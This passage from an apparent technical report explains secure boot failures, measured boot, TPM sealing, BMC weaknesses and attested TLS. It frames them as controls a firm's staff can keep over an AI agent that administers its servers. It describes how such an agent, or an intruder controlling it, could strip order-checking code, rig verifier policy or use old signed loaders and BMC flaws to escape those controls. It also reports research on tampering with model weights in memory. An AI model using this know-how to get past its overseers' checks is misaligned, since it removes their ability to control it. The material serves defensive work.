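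Sometimes the firmware doesn't apply the check. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-2296* (2025) records a flaw in EDK II that let an unverified kernel start in "direct boot mode", where the firmware receives the kernel directly instead of through a boot loader. In September 2026 the CERT Coordination Center described machines whose makers had left a diagnostic shell in the firmware. An attacker who could edit the list of start-up options could bypass the controls meant to stop the shell from running.

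### Faults in unchangeable code

In September 2019 a researcher using the pseudonym axi0mX published checkm8, which exploits a USB-handling fault in the read-only start-up code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. An attacker needs the phone in hand and a cable, and the effect disappears when the phone restarts. Because the code is read-only, Apple could not fix the fault in the hundreds of millions of devices that had the affected chips. Newer chips don't have the fault.

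checkm8 is a good argument for keeping the first code tiny. Apple's had to include USB support so that a phone with damaged software could still be restored, and the mistake was in that convenience. Leaving it out would have meant throwing away more broken phones.

### Why revocation is slow

Revoking a faulty boot loader requires adding its hash to a list and getting the new list to every affected machine. A machine that receives the list too early may not start.

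The BlackLotus repair shows the difficulty. Microsoft released a further fix in May 2023 but left the revocations off by default. The old Windows boot loader was on installation discs, recovery drives, backups and network start-up servers all over the world, and none of these would work on a machine that refused it. There were also too many vulnerable versions to list individually. Microsoft decided to revoke the 2011 certificate behind all of them, which required each machine to go through the steps in order:

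1. Add the replacement certificate, from 2023, to the allowed list.
2. Install a boot loader signed under the new certificate.
3. Put the old certificate on the revoked list.

A machine that took the third step before the second would be unable to run its own boot loader. Even reformatting the disk does not undo the revocation, because the list is stored in the firmware. Microsoft therefore left the timing to administrators and said it would not enforce the change before January 2026, four years after it fixed the flaw that BlackLotus exploited.

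The revoked list also has limited space. According to the shim project's documentation, a single incident in 2020, a GRUB2 flaw called BootHole, added three certificates and 150 hashes to the list, using 10 of the 32 kilobytes available on a typical machine. Three such incidents would nearly fill it, so Linux developers invented SBAT's generation numbers. But in August 2024 a Windows update raised the minimum generation number on some computers that also had Linux installed, and their Linux systems stopped starting.

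The delay is often just neglect. The CERT Coordination Center contacted most of the companies concerned with the signed shells in March 2026. When it published three months later, 22 of the 27 had given it no statement. The signatures on AMD's affected products still verify, but AMD replied that the products were past the end of security support.

Fixing the firmware itself takes at least as long, because each computer maker has to adapt and test the new code for each model. The EDK II developers merged the fix for the network flaw on 15 October. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that HPE had updates for many of its servers by mid-November, while Supermicro was offering them for many older boards only on request. Anthropic estimates that critical UEFI fixes take 6 to 12 months or more to reach machines in use, so some servers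 will probably still have this flaw in late 2027.

### The certificates that expired in 2026

Microsoft's original secure boot certificates date from 2011 and were valid for 15 years. Its key exchange key and its certificate for third-party boot loaders expired in June 2026, and its certificate for Windows itself expired in October. UEFI firmware generally ignores expiry dates when it checks a boot loader, so the expirations were unlikely to stop computers from starting, although some owners feared they would. The firmware ignores the dates because it has no reliable clock to compare them with. A flat battery, for example, can reset a machine's clock to an earlier year, such as 2010.

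An outdated machine loses the ability to accept later changes. Without the 2023 key exchange key, it rejects any new revocations that Microsoft signs only with that key. Adding a key exchange key requires a signature from the holder of the platform key, usually the computer's maker. If the maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting the machine, the machine's owner has to install the new key by hand.

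The certificate's expiry did not retire old software, as ESET's 11 shims showed within weeks. SC Media's *Old Microsoft-signed UEFI applications can bypass Secure Boot* (2026), from 14 July, explains that attackers could still use the shims after their certificate expired because nobody had revoked them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts find attackers can exploit decades-old UEFI flaws to gain access*, reported a day later that they had been revoked. Revocation protects a machine only once its own copy of the revoked list includes the 11 files, so the expired signatures will keep working indefinitely on a machine that nobody updates.

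### Which failures could replace the signing service

Suppose the firm's signing service runs on a small separate machine, and the chain of checks includes the service. On an affected machine, any of these failures could let altered software replace the service and sign the agent's own orders with the firm's key. The failures differ a good deal in what an attacker needs first.

| Failure | What the attacker needs first | What would protect the signing machine |
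|---|---|---|
| Published platform key (PKfail) | Administrator's rights | The firm's own platform key |
| Stolen Boot Guard key (MSI) | A way to write to the firmware's flash memory | A board whose maker has kept its key secret |
| Signed but faulty boot loader (BlackLotus, CVE-2024-7344, old shims) | Administrator's rights or physical access | An allowed list that accepts only the firm's own software |
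| Malformed logo (LogoFAIL) | Administrator's rights or physical access | Updated firmware |
| EDK II network flaw | Access to the network during a network start | Starting from a local disk |
| Fault in read-only code (checkm8) | Physical access | A chip without the fault |

The firm can rule out most of these on the signing machine by keeping the agent's credentials off the machine and its BMC, locking the room, starting the machine from a local disk and installing its own keys. The short allowed list that comes with using its own keys is the most valuable of these measures, because it blocks signed loaders with faults that nobody has discovered yet. However, graphics and network cards often carry start-up code signed by Microsoft, so a machine that no longer accepts Microsoft's certificate may start with a blank screen or not at all. The firm can add the hashes of that code to the allowed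 list for the few cards it uses, which is reasonable for one small machine but tedious for a thousand.

The servers are harder to protect because the firm's agent has administrator's rights on every one of them as part of its job. Security advisories often note that an attack requires those rights, which is some reassurance for a laptop but not for these servers. If the agent, or an intruder who controls it, can start a server with an old shim and an altered kernel, it can remove the code that verifies the staff's orders. That server would then no longer obey the signing service, even though the service itself was intact. The firm therefore needs its own keys on the servers too, and someone other than the agent has to control the servers' firmware settings.

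Staff can't tell from a server's settings whether it has already run unsigned code. In Google's test, secure boot was still enabled while the machine ran an unsigned system. The CERT Coordination Center warns that malicious code that starts this early can evade security software completely and survive reinstalling the operating system.

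## Measured boot: recording what was started

Staff could answer that question if each server kept a record of what it had started and later software couldn't rewrite that record. Measured boot produces such a record. Before running the next stage, each stage computes and stores a hash of it, called a measurement. Measured boot doesn't block any stage, unlike secure boot, which refuses to run a stage whose signature is invalid.

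Servers can use secure boot and measured boot together, and they catch different problems. An old kernel with a known fault can pass secure boot if its signature is valid. Its hash differs from the repaired version's, so the measured boot record shows which version ran.

### Registers and the event log

PCs and servers usually keep the record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or firmware component that stores measurements and keys. A typical TPM has 24 platform configuration registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only "extend" the register, and Google's *CVE-2021-42299* gives the rule:

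new value = H(old value ‖ measurement),

where ‖ joins two strings end to end. The registers for the start-up process return to zero when the machine restarts. If the firmware, boot loader and kernel have measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, a register that records all three goes through these values:

R₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁)
R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ m₂)
R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ m₃)

A toy version shows the effect. It replaces H with a function that multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement, squares the result and keeps the last three digits. The measurements are 112 for the firmware, 245 for the boot loader and 378 for the kernel. The register starts at 0, so the first step gives 112² = 12,544 and the register then holds 544.

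| What the machine starts | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, boot loader, kernel | 544 | 129 | 225 |
| Altered firmware (113) | 769 | 704 | 100 |
| Altered boot loader (246) | 544 | 884 | 900 |
| Altered kernel (379) | 544 | 129 | 756 |
| Kernel before boot loader | 544 | 100 | 025 |

The toy rule has only 1,000 possible values, so it would often give two different start-ups the same result. With SHA-256, an intruder who altered the boot loader would have to find an extra measurement that returns the register to its expected value, which is as hard as finding an input that produces a digest chosen in advance. The intruder also can't keep the altered loader's hash out of the register, because the firmware records it before the loader runs.

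The firmware records its measurements in several registers. Register 0 covers the firmware's own code, register 4 the boot loader, and register 7 the secure boot settings. If the firm's agent used a BMC password to turn off secure boot, register 7 would hold a different value after the next restart.

A register value doesn't show which component changed, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists every measurement with a description. The log is ordinary data that an intruder can edit, so a program checks it by applying the extension rule to each entry in turn and comparing the result with the register. In the toy example, a log that lists 112, 245 and 378 gives 225, so if the register holds 900, the log is false. The TPM can also sign its register values so that the machine can send them to another party as evidence (remote attestation).

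The checker also has to know which values to expect. Every firmware update changes them, and a harmless repair can too. For example, NVIDIA designed a repair for some of its Hopper processors that permanently turns off faulty memory channels. The company later warned that the repair changes the processor's measurements, and that any resulting failed checks are not a security vulnerability. An operator who sees many such alarms may start to ignore them.

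### Sealing a secret to the registers

A TPM can also seal a secret, which means encrypting it so that the TPM decrypts it only while chosen registers hold chosen values. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can protect its keys this way.

The firm could seal its signing key to the start-up registers of the signing machine. If someone then started the machine with an altered kernel, the registers would hold the wrong values and the TPM would not release the key. The altered service would run, but it couldn't sign anything. Measured boot alone only records what was started, so sealing adds a way to block signing even if nobody reads the log.

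A legitimate kernel update has the same effect as a malicious one, so the staff have to reseal the key for the new values before they restart. Newer TPMs can instead accept any set of values that the firm has signed. Either way, the staff need a recovery copy of the key in case something goes wrong, but sealing the key achieves nothing if the agent can read that copy.

Once the TPM releases a key into ordinary memory, it no longer protects that key. It is safer to keep the signing key inside the TPM and allow its use only while the registers hold the expected values, although researchers have stolen keys from some TPM chips. An intruder who takes over the signing service after start-up can still use the key, because the registers still hold those values.

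### What the registers cannot show

A TPM only stores the measurements that other components send it, so a component that no stage measures leaves no trace in its registers. Standard measured boot covers the firmware, the boot loader and usually the kernel. The firm's signing service and the model's weights load later, so the kernel has to measure them. Linux can do this with its Integrity Measurement Architecture, but the firm has to turn it on and choose which files it covers. Network cards, disks and the BMC have their own processors and firmware, which may not appear in the registers.

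A measurement also describes a component only at the moment it loads, so, like secure boot, it misses an intruder who takes over a running kernel months later. A takeover can also happen during start-up. In Google's laboratory test of the EDK II network flaw, the attacking code took over genuine firmware whose correct hash was already in the register. The compromised firmware would then have been responsible for measuring whatever came next, so a clean record from that server would prove little.

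Some processors can take a new measurement without a restart, using the same kind of instruction as Flicker, and record it in a separate group of registers. The firm can use this to measure a kernel without relying on the firmware's earlier measurements. But the new measurement is also a snapshot, so it goes out of date as soon as an intruder exploits a fault in the running kernel.

### When the measurements themselves were false

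The flaw CVE-2021-42299 shows what can happen when firmware omits a measurement. A TPM can keep a separate set of platform configuration registers (PCRs) for each hash function. On Microsoft's Surface Pro 3 tablet, firmware up to version 3.11.2550 recorded measurements in the registers for SHA-1, an older hash function, but left the start-up registers for SHA-256 at zero. An attacker could start an unmeasured operating system and then fill the empty registers with the values of a healthy Windows machine. The TPM, working correctly, would produce what Google called "an honest SHA256 PCR quote over dishonest measurements" (a quote is a signed statement of the registers' values). Microsoft's service for checking the health of devices would then certify the tablet as healthy.

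The practical danger was modest. BleepingComputer reported that an attacker needed physical access to the tablet or its owner's credentials. STAR Labs' *CVE-2021-42299* (2021) rates the flaw's severity at 5.6 out of 10 and records no exploitation. BleepingComputer says Microsoft released a fix, but STAR Labs lists the fix as unavailable. According to The Hacker News, the Surface Pro 4 and Surface Book were not affected, but other makers' machines with similar firmware might be. Google advises that firmware should extend every set of registers in use. A buyer can check for the fault by starting a new machine and looking for start-up registers that are still zero.

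In 2013, researchers at MITRE found a more basic weakness in a Dell laptop. The code that made the first measurement was stored in rewritable flash memory, so altered firmware could send the TPM the hash of the original version. The first measuring code is a root of trust, and no earlier stage can detect a false value from it. To address this, the processor in some Intel servers measures the first module before any firmware runs.

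In 2018 South Korean researchers described another way to get false values into the registers. On some PCs the registers reset to zero when the machine woke from sleep, so software could refill them with any measurements. Manufacturers issued firmware updates. Servers rarely sleep, so the flaw matters less to the firm.

### The management controller

The BMC is the hardest component to cover on an AI server. It usually starts before the main processor and runs its own operating system, while the TPM records what the main processor's firmware sends it. Altering the BMC may therefore leave the TPM's registers unchanged.

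NVIDIA's security researchers examined a BMC firmware package common in data centres, without its source code. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. One flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC before logging in, and the firmware lacked standard defences that would have made this harder. The firmware also stored encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypt them. After taking control of the BMC, the team got into the server's main operating system without any password for it. They could also rewrite the main firmware's stored settings and switch off secure boot, which they confirmed in a test.

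Measured boot would detect part of this attack, because the change to secure boot would alter register 7 at the next restart. It would not detect the intruder in the BMC, who could repeat the attack later.

American Megatrends, the supplier whose test key caused PKfail, wrote the firmware, which other server makers also use, and has since patched it. NVIDIA advises operators to put BMCs on an isolated network, install updates quickly, log changes to BMC firmware and settings, and ask vendors how they build and test that firmware.

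Many operators haven't taken even the first step. In July 2026, Plumb (2026) reported in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* that more than 36,000 internet-reachable BMCs still had a flaw from 2013. In August, the security company runZero disclosed over a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. According to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, the company's scans found 86,000 BMCs on the internet and 120,000 on internal networks. In September, runZero's todb (2026) also described in *Lights Out* critical flaws in the open-source firmware OpenBMC that let attackers bypass its login or gain extra privileges.

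The firm's agent already works inside the network, so keeping BMCs off the internet protects them from outsiders but not from the agent. Protecting them from the agent requires a management network that it cannot reach. The agent would then have to update firmware and restart crashed servers without the BMC, or ask a person to do those jobs.

### Changing a model after it has loaded

On 29 October 2026 the firmware security company Eclypsium published research, done with NVIDIA, on how an intruder could change a model's answers without replacing its files. Garland (2026) says in the company's blog post *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that such a compromise could affect a model's reasoning and escape traditional security controls. Eclypsium had given the research exclusively to CNN, where Lyngaas (2026) reported it in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research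 shows*.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), from Taipei, gives a fuller account and describes two tests. In one, researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

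Measured boot would not detect this change, even if the firm had measured the weights file. The file on disk is genuine and its hash is correct, but the weights in memory no longer match it. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap".

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells monitoring for AI infrastructure. It is also not entirely independent of NVIDIA, since Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for startups. 何 reports that an NVIDIA spokesperson said the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this kind of attack. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the research.

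These accounts can all be true. Software with enough privileges can normally change data in memory, which is why the attack works where the protections are missing or switched off. The demonstration doesn't show how many AI servers in use are in that condition.

The attack also does not depend on the BMC. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that Eclypsium includes management processors among the layers that control a running model, but that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An earlier Eclypsium article, *securing supply chains for genai models and hardware*, claims that a backdoor in the BMC of an NVIDIA DGX server could control all the software on it, including models. NVIDIA's review makes that plausible, since its team got from the BMC into the main operating system.

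This weakens the power of the firm's staff to decide which model runs. Even if they require a signature for every new model file, an intruder who controls the host could edit the approved model in memory. According to Geller, the report warns that a subtle change could lead a model to choose unsafe software components or weaken the checks on certificates. Either behavior could do a lot of damage in an agent that installs updates on every server. Reloading the weights from disk would remove the change, but the staff could not tell from the registers that they needed to do it.

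### Separate chips that check the BMC

One defence against an altered BMC is a separate, simpler chip that starts first. It keeps the BMC switched off while it measures the BMC's firmware and checks the signature, then lets the BMC start. Some of these chips can also restore a clean copy of the firmware. Other machines can request the measurements from the chip, so they don't have to rely on the BMC's own report of its firmware.

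Some AI servers already have such chips. NVIDIA's DGX H100 has what the company calls an external root of trust for its BMC, and another for the main firmware. Google and Microsoft designed such chips, Titan and Cerberus, for their own data centres. Buyers can't assume that every AI server has one, or that it covers the BMC, so the firm has to ask its supplier.

The chip would detect a backdoor that an intruder had written into the BMC's firmware, but it would not have stopped NVIDIA's nine exploits, which worked against genuine firmware with the correct hash. The check can also have flaws. In September 2025 Binarly disclosed two ways to get malicious firmware past the checks on Supermicro BMCs, one of which also defeated the BMC's root-of-trust feature.

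The firm's signing machine sits in a locked room and needs no remote administration, so the firm can avoid the problem there by choosing a board without a BMC.

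## Remote attestation: proving to others what is running

A compromised server could display false values for its TPM's registers, so staff can rely on the registers only if they can read them without depending on the rest of the machine. With remote attestation, the TPM or a similar component signs the register values with a private attestation key that the server's software cannot read.

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most internet standards. The attester is the machine that produces signed evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence against a policy. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for example by sending the attester a secret. Endorsers, usually manufacturers, vouch for the attester's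 hardware, and reference value providers supply the measurements the verifier should expect.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a manager at the firm wants to instruct the signing service to approve a new model. The manager's laptop checks the signing machine first, so the laptop is both verifier and relying party.

1. The laptop generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the signing machine.
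2. The machine's TPM signs a quote, which in simplified form is s = Sign(attestation key, H(register values ‖ nonce)). The machine returns the quote with its event log and certificates.
3. The laptop follows the certificates from the attestation key to the TPM's manufacturer. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, describe the link between them: each TPM has an endorsement key that its manufacturer can certify, and a verifier uses it to confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM.
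4. The laptop checks the signature and the nonce. A quote that an intruder recorded last month would fail because it contains an old nonce.
5. The laptop recomputes the registers from the event log and compares each measurement with its list of expected values.
6. If everything matches, the laptop sends the instruction. Otherwise it withholds the instruction and warns the manager.

### Who controls the verifier

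Larger organisations often run the verifier as a separate service. Birkholz and colleagues describe two arrangements. In the passport model, the attester obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to each relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. Reusing a passport result saves work, but the result may be out of date by the time a relying party receives it.

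Under either arrangement, whoever sets the verifier's policy decides which software passes. If the firm's agent administered the verifier, the agent could add the hash of an altered kernel to the expected values, and that kernel would pass every later check. The verifier therefore belongs to the part of the system that people have to control and keep small.

The verifier is hard to keep small because each kind of hardware has its own evidence format, and the verifier has to parse data that an attacker may have written. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustMee* that existing verifiers run a native plugin for each format, so a bug in one plugin can compromise the checks for all of them. Their design runs each format's checking code in a sandbox, which adds less than 3 milliseconds for AMD's evidence when the host accelerates the cryptography. The sandbox contains the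 damage from an exploited bug, but a faulty checker can still approve bad evidence from its own platform. The firm can avoid most of these problems for its signing machine, since one machine needs only one format.

### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

A TPM quote covers the machine from the firmware up, so the verifier needs an expected value for every piece. The verifier needs fewer values for a confidential virtual machine, which runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), because the host's operating system and hypervisor are outside its trusted computing base. In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, a security processor inside the chip hashes the virtual machine's initial memory and signs a report. It derives the signing key from a secret unique to the chip and from its own firmware version, so a machine with old firmware can't sign reports as an updated one. The virtual machine can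 add 64 bytes of its own data to the report.

Intel's TDX offers a similar service through a signing program in its own protected memory. TDX may depend on more trusted components than Intel says. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* found that integrity, freshness and secrecy could all fail under Intel's stated trusted computing base once the analysis included the initialisation phase.

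AI models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, so a verifier needs evidence about the GPU too. NVIDIA has offered this since its H100. Each GPU has a private key that NVIDIA certifies. A driver inside the confidential virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the GPU and requests a signed report on its firmware and settings. The verifier compares the report with values that NVIDIA publishes for each release. The report does not cover the model in the GPU's memory.

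RFC 9334 describes a general pattern for joining such reports, called a composite device. A lead attester collects evidence from the other components and adds its own evidence about how they fit together. In an AI server, the confidential virtual machine can be the lead attester. It can put a hash of the GPU's report into the 64 spare bytes of its own report, so that the processor's signature covers both. Or it can check the GPU itself, in which case the remote verifier has to recognise the checking program among the virtual machine's measurements. Two valid reports that arrive together show only that a genuine virtual machine and a genuine GPU exist somewhere. The encrypted session connects the two, and the verifier can rely on that session only if it recognises the driver that opened it.

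The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI recommends making the decryption of sensitive data depend on attestation. The firm could encrypt the approved model's weights and release the key only to servers that pass attestation. An altered server then couldn't load the approved model, although it could still run a different one.

### Where the expected values come from

When a verifier compares hashes, someone has to decide which hashes are good. The firm could trust the software supplier's hashes, or record them on a machine it believes is clean. For open-source software, it can do better by rebuilding the program from source and computing the hash itself.

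Matching an attested binary to its published source code requires a reproducible build, one that turns the same source into the same bytes on any computer. Ordinary builds often differ because compilers and packaging tools insert the date, a folder name, or a list of files in whatever order the disk returned them. Developers have to remove these variations and publish the exact versions of the tools they used. Once several outsiders get the same result, a supplier can't hide a backdoor in the binary without also putting it in the source, except through the compiler attack that Thompson described. Most server firmware, however, has no public source to rebuild.

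A supplier could also sign a special version for one victim. Public append-only logs make this hard to hide. The supplier enters the hash of every release in the log, and verifiers reject software that isn't in it. The log arranges the hashes in a tree. For eight releases with hashes h₁ to h₈, the log operator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value R remains, which the operator signs. To confirm that release 3 is in the log, a verifier needs only h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₈, where h₁₂ covers the first two releases and h₅₈ the last four:

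h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
h₁₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)
R = H(h₁₄ ‖ h₅₈)

A log with a million releases needs about 20 hashes instead of three. A similar calculation confirms that a newer tree still contains all of an older one, so the operator can't quietly delete an entry. The operator could still show different trees to different people, so independent witnesses compare the signed values to guard against this. Apple publishes the software for its Private Cloud Compute servers in such a log. The log doesn't stop a supplier from releasing bad software openly, so it helps only if somebody examines new entries.

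### Four separate claims

When people say that a machine has "passed attestation," they may mean any of four things, each of which needs its own support.

| Claim | What supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | A signature and certificates that lead to the manufacturer | A genuine chip may run an intruder's software |
| The software is the expected software | Measurements that match trusted expected values | The software may have faults, or an intruder may have taken it over since it started |
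| The party on this connection is that machine | Evidence tied to the keys of this connection | The machine may be in an attacker's building |
| The machine is in a trustworthy place | A statement from whoever controls the building | That organisation may be careless or dishonest |

Authentication in protocols such as Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects web traffic, establishes the other party's network name but gives no assurance about its hardware and software (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*). Engineers have therefore combined TLS with attestation and call the result attested TLS.

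### Valid evidence from another machine

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) formally analyses two of these combinations, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. Both send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client can confirm that it has reached a TEE running the right software, but not whose TEE it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any server that runs the same software. According to Usama and Peg (2026), this is possible because no certificate identifies the server and the measurements don't include its name.

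Diversion to a compromised server is dangerous, though diversion to another honest server might do little harm. The IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes an attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of a single machine, located anywhere. Researchers have extracted such keys from genuine processors.

Restoring the certificate prevents diversion but does not prevent the related relay attack, in which a client accepts evidence from one machine while talking to another. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the TLS handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up the keys. Using ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a formal description of a protocol, they found all seven insecure. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity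 score of 7.5 out of 10.

The most common of the seven methods ties the evidence to a fresh challenge and the server's public key. The evidence remains valid for that key even if someone steals the matching private key and uses it on another machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the thief can forward each request to the genuine service, so the client gets the right answers and sees nothing wrong.

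Researchers disagree about how likely such a theft is. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) argues that if attested TLS is well designed, the theft would require physical access to the machine, assuming that keys don't leak through software bugs. Sardar and colleagues reply that a key may be predictable from the start. In 2025 AMD disclosed that some Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success. Keys have also leaked through software, as in the Heartbleed bug of 2014. At the firm, a leak might not even require a bug, because an agent that runs the servers may well renew their TLS certificates and have access to the private keys.

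The people who found the flaw reported it to a vendor in October 2025. In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its own vulnerable implementation, and the affected draft standard's authors withdrew it a day later. The finders say Meta's AI system and Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems, were still vulnerable in September. In a talk also called *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar said that the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the attacks.

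### Tying evidence to the connection

The repairs use a value that exists only for the current connection. TLS creates one through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two parties agree on a secret by sending each other only public values. In a toy version, each side raises 5 to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. The client picks 6 and sends 8, and the server picks 15 and sends 19. Each then raises the value it received to its own secret power:

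19⁶ mod 23 = 2
8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

To read the traffic, an intruder between the client and server has to run a separate exchange with each. If the intruder used a secret power of 13 with the client and 9 with the server, the shared secrets would be 18 and 10, respectively.

*Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, 2025) puts a hash of the shared secret and the handshake messages into the evidence. In the toy case, the genuine server's evidence contains a hash made with 10, but the client expects one made with 18, so it ends the connection. The check still works if someone has stolen the server's TLS key. If the attestation key leaks instead, the certificate still identifies the server.

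Gu and colleagues' system, TLSLatch, ties the evidence to the server's one-time public value, 19 in the toy case. An intruder could repeat that number to the client but couldn't compute the shared secret without the server's private value, 15. A trusted program inside the virtual machine must confirm that the public value came from a live connection there. Otherwise, an intruder could obtain evidence for a value of their own. TLSLatch needs no changes to applications or TLS libraries and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds.

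Usama and Tiru (2026) propose a different approach to the IETF, which is to finish the handshake and then exchange evidence in messages tied to the completed connection.

| Repair | Measured cost | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the shared secret (Weinhold and colleagues) | 6 ms to produce a report on AMD's SEV-SNP, 210 ms on a separate TPM chip | A small change to the TLS library |
| Server's one-time public value (Gu and colleagues) | 2.9 to 5.8 ms for a small request, and 0.4% to 4.6% for a 64 MB transfer | A trusted program in the virtual machine and another on the client |
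| Evidence after the handshake | More than double the set-up time once the network delay reaches 10 ms each way | Extra messages between client and server |

The figure for evidence sent after the handshake comes from Weinhold and colleagues' reconstruction of older designs, so the current proposal may perform differently. The delay occurs only once per connection, so it hardly matters if the connection lasts for hours.

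For busy services, the chip's speed is a harder limit. On Gu and colleagues' test server, the chip took 3.4 ms per report, which allows at most about 300 a second, and TLSLatch levelled off at around 270 requests a second. A batch mode that checks many connections with one report reached almost 2,900, but confirmation came more than four seconds after the oldest connection in a batch. The client has already sent its data by then, so the batch mode can reveal a substitution only afterwards.

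The IETF has not settled on a design. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) still proposes attestation within the handshake. Sardar and colleagues object that this proposal doesn't include the shared secret, and more generally that evidence inside the handshake may never be enough. TLS derives the keys for application data from the whole handshake, including messages that follow the evidence, so the evidence can't cover those keys. This is a good argument for attesting after the handshake, at least where a few extra milliseconds don't matter.

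### Where the machine is

Ordinary attestation doesn't include the machine's location. Sakurai's solution uses the unique identifier that major TEEs expose for each processor. An organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of every machine it owns, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the evidence matches one of these certificates. In tests, this added about 5 ms.

AMD's version serves registered cloud providers, and Intel's works only with Intel's TEEs. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared public registry that links processors to physical locations. Its members may visit a site to confirm an entry, and a majority of them must approve each addition.

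Sakurai's certificate shows who registered a machine but not where the machine is now. If a thief took a registered server out of the building, the server's evidence would still match until the owner revoked the certificate.

### What the firm learns from its signing service

Because the firm has only one signing machine, its laptops can accept that machine's TPM alone, rather than every TPM the manufacturer has certified. Birkholz and colleagues describe this stricter option, in which the verifier stores the attester's own key. Staff can record the TPM's public attestation key when they install the machine in its locked room. If the evidence is also tied to the connection, a successful check shows the manager that the laptop is connected to the machine the firm installed, and that this machine started the expected software. A delay of 210 ms is trivial for a service that signs a few orders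 a day.

The manager still doesn't know whether someone has exploited the service since it started, or whether anyone has moved the machine. The firm needs a door alarm to help detect a move.

Protecting less code can also leave a gap. Suppose the firm put only the signing function in an enclave, a TEE that protects part of a program. Sasaki and colleagues point out that the enclave's evidence remains valid even if a malicious program is calling the enclave. An altered program could pass the agent's orders to the genuine signing function. Their remedy is to measure the calling program too, but this brings the firmware, the boot loader and the whole Linux kernel back into the trusted computing base.

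The firm can also require attestation evidence from the servers that the agent runs. If the agent restarted a server with the order-checking code removed, the server's measurements would change. Withholding the hourly permit might not stop that server, because the missing code might be what enforces the permit. The relying party therefore has to control something the server needs. RFC 9334's examples include network equipment that admits only devices with acceptable evidence, and a protected timer that restarts a machine unless the timer regularly receives fresh results about the machine's health. Either could cut off or restart an altered server without the agent's cooperation, provided that the agent doesn't administer the equipment or the timer.

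## When the hardware that vouches for a machine is compromised

Every attestation exchange ends with a signature, so the evidence can be trusted only if the attestation key is secret. Researchers have extracted secret keys from TPMs and from AMD and Intel server processors. Some of these attacks require placing a circuit board inside the server, but others work over a network.

### What a thief can do with one key

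An intruder who breaks into a server can read and alter what runs there. If the intruder also steals the server's attestation key, they can make any other computer pass as that server running the software the verifier expects, even if that computer is somewhere else and has no protective hardware. Verifiers will accept the forged attestations until somebody notices the theft and the manufacturer revokes the key's certificate. Sakurai points out that revocation may take time even after someone reports the problem.

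The danger grows with the number of chips a verifier accepts. Suppose that each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having lost its key, independently of the others. For a verifier that accepts any of 100,000 chips, the chance that at least one stolen key would satisfy it is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 99.995%.

For a verifier that accepts one particular chip, the chance is 0.01%. These figures are invented, but they show why it helps for the firm's laptops to accept only the signing machine's own key. If the laptops accept any chip on a list, a thief can pick the weakest one, which may be an old model in a garage.

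### Keys that leaked from TPMs

In 2017, Matus Nemec and colleagues announced a flaw called ROCA in Infineon chips. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Infineon's code chose its primes from a small family with a common structure, so an attacker could work out the private key from the public one. For the usual 2,048-bit keys, this cost at most a few tens of thousands of dollars in rented computing. The flaw affected TPMs in many laptops and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Infineon and the computer makers issued firmware updates, but owners also had to replace every key the old code had generated.

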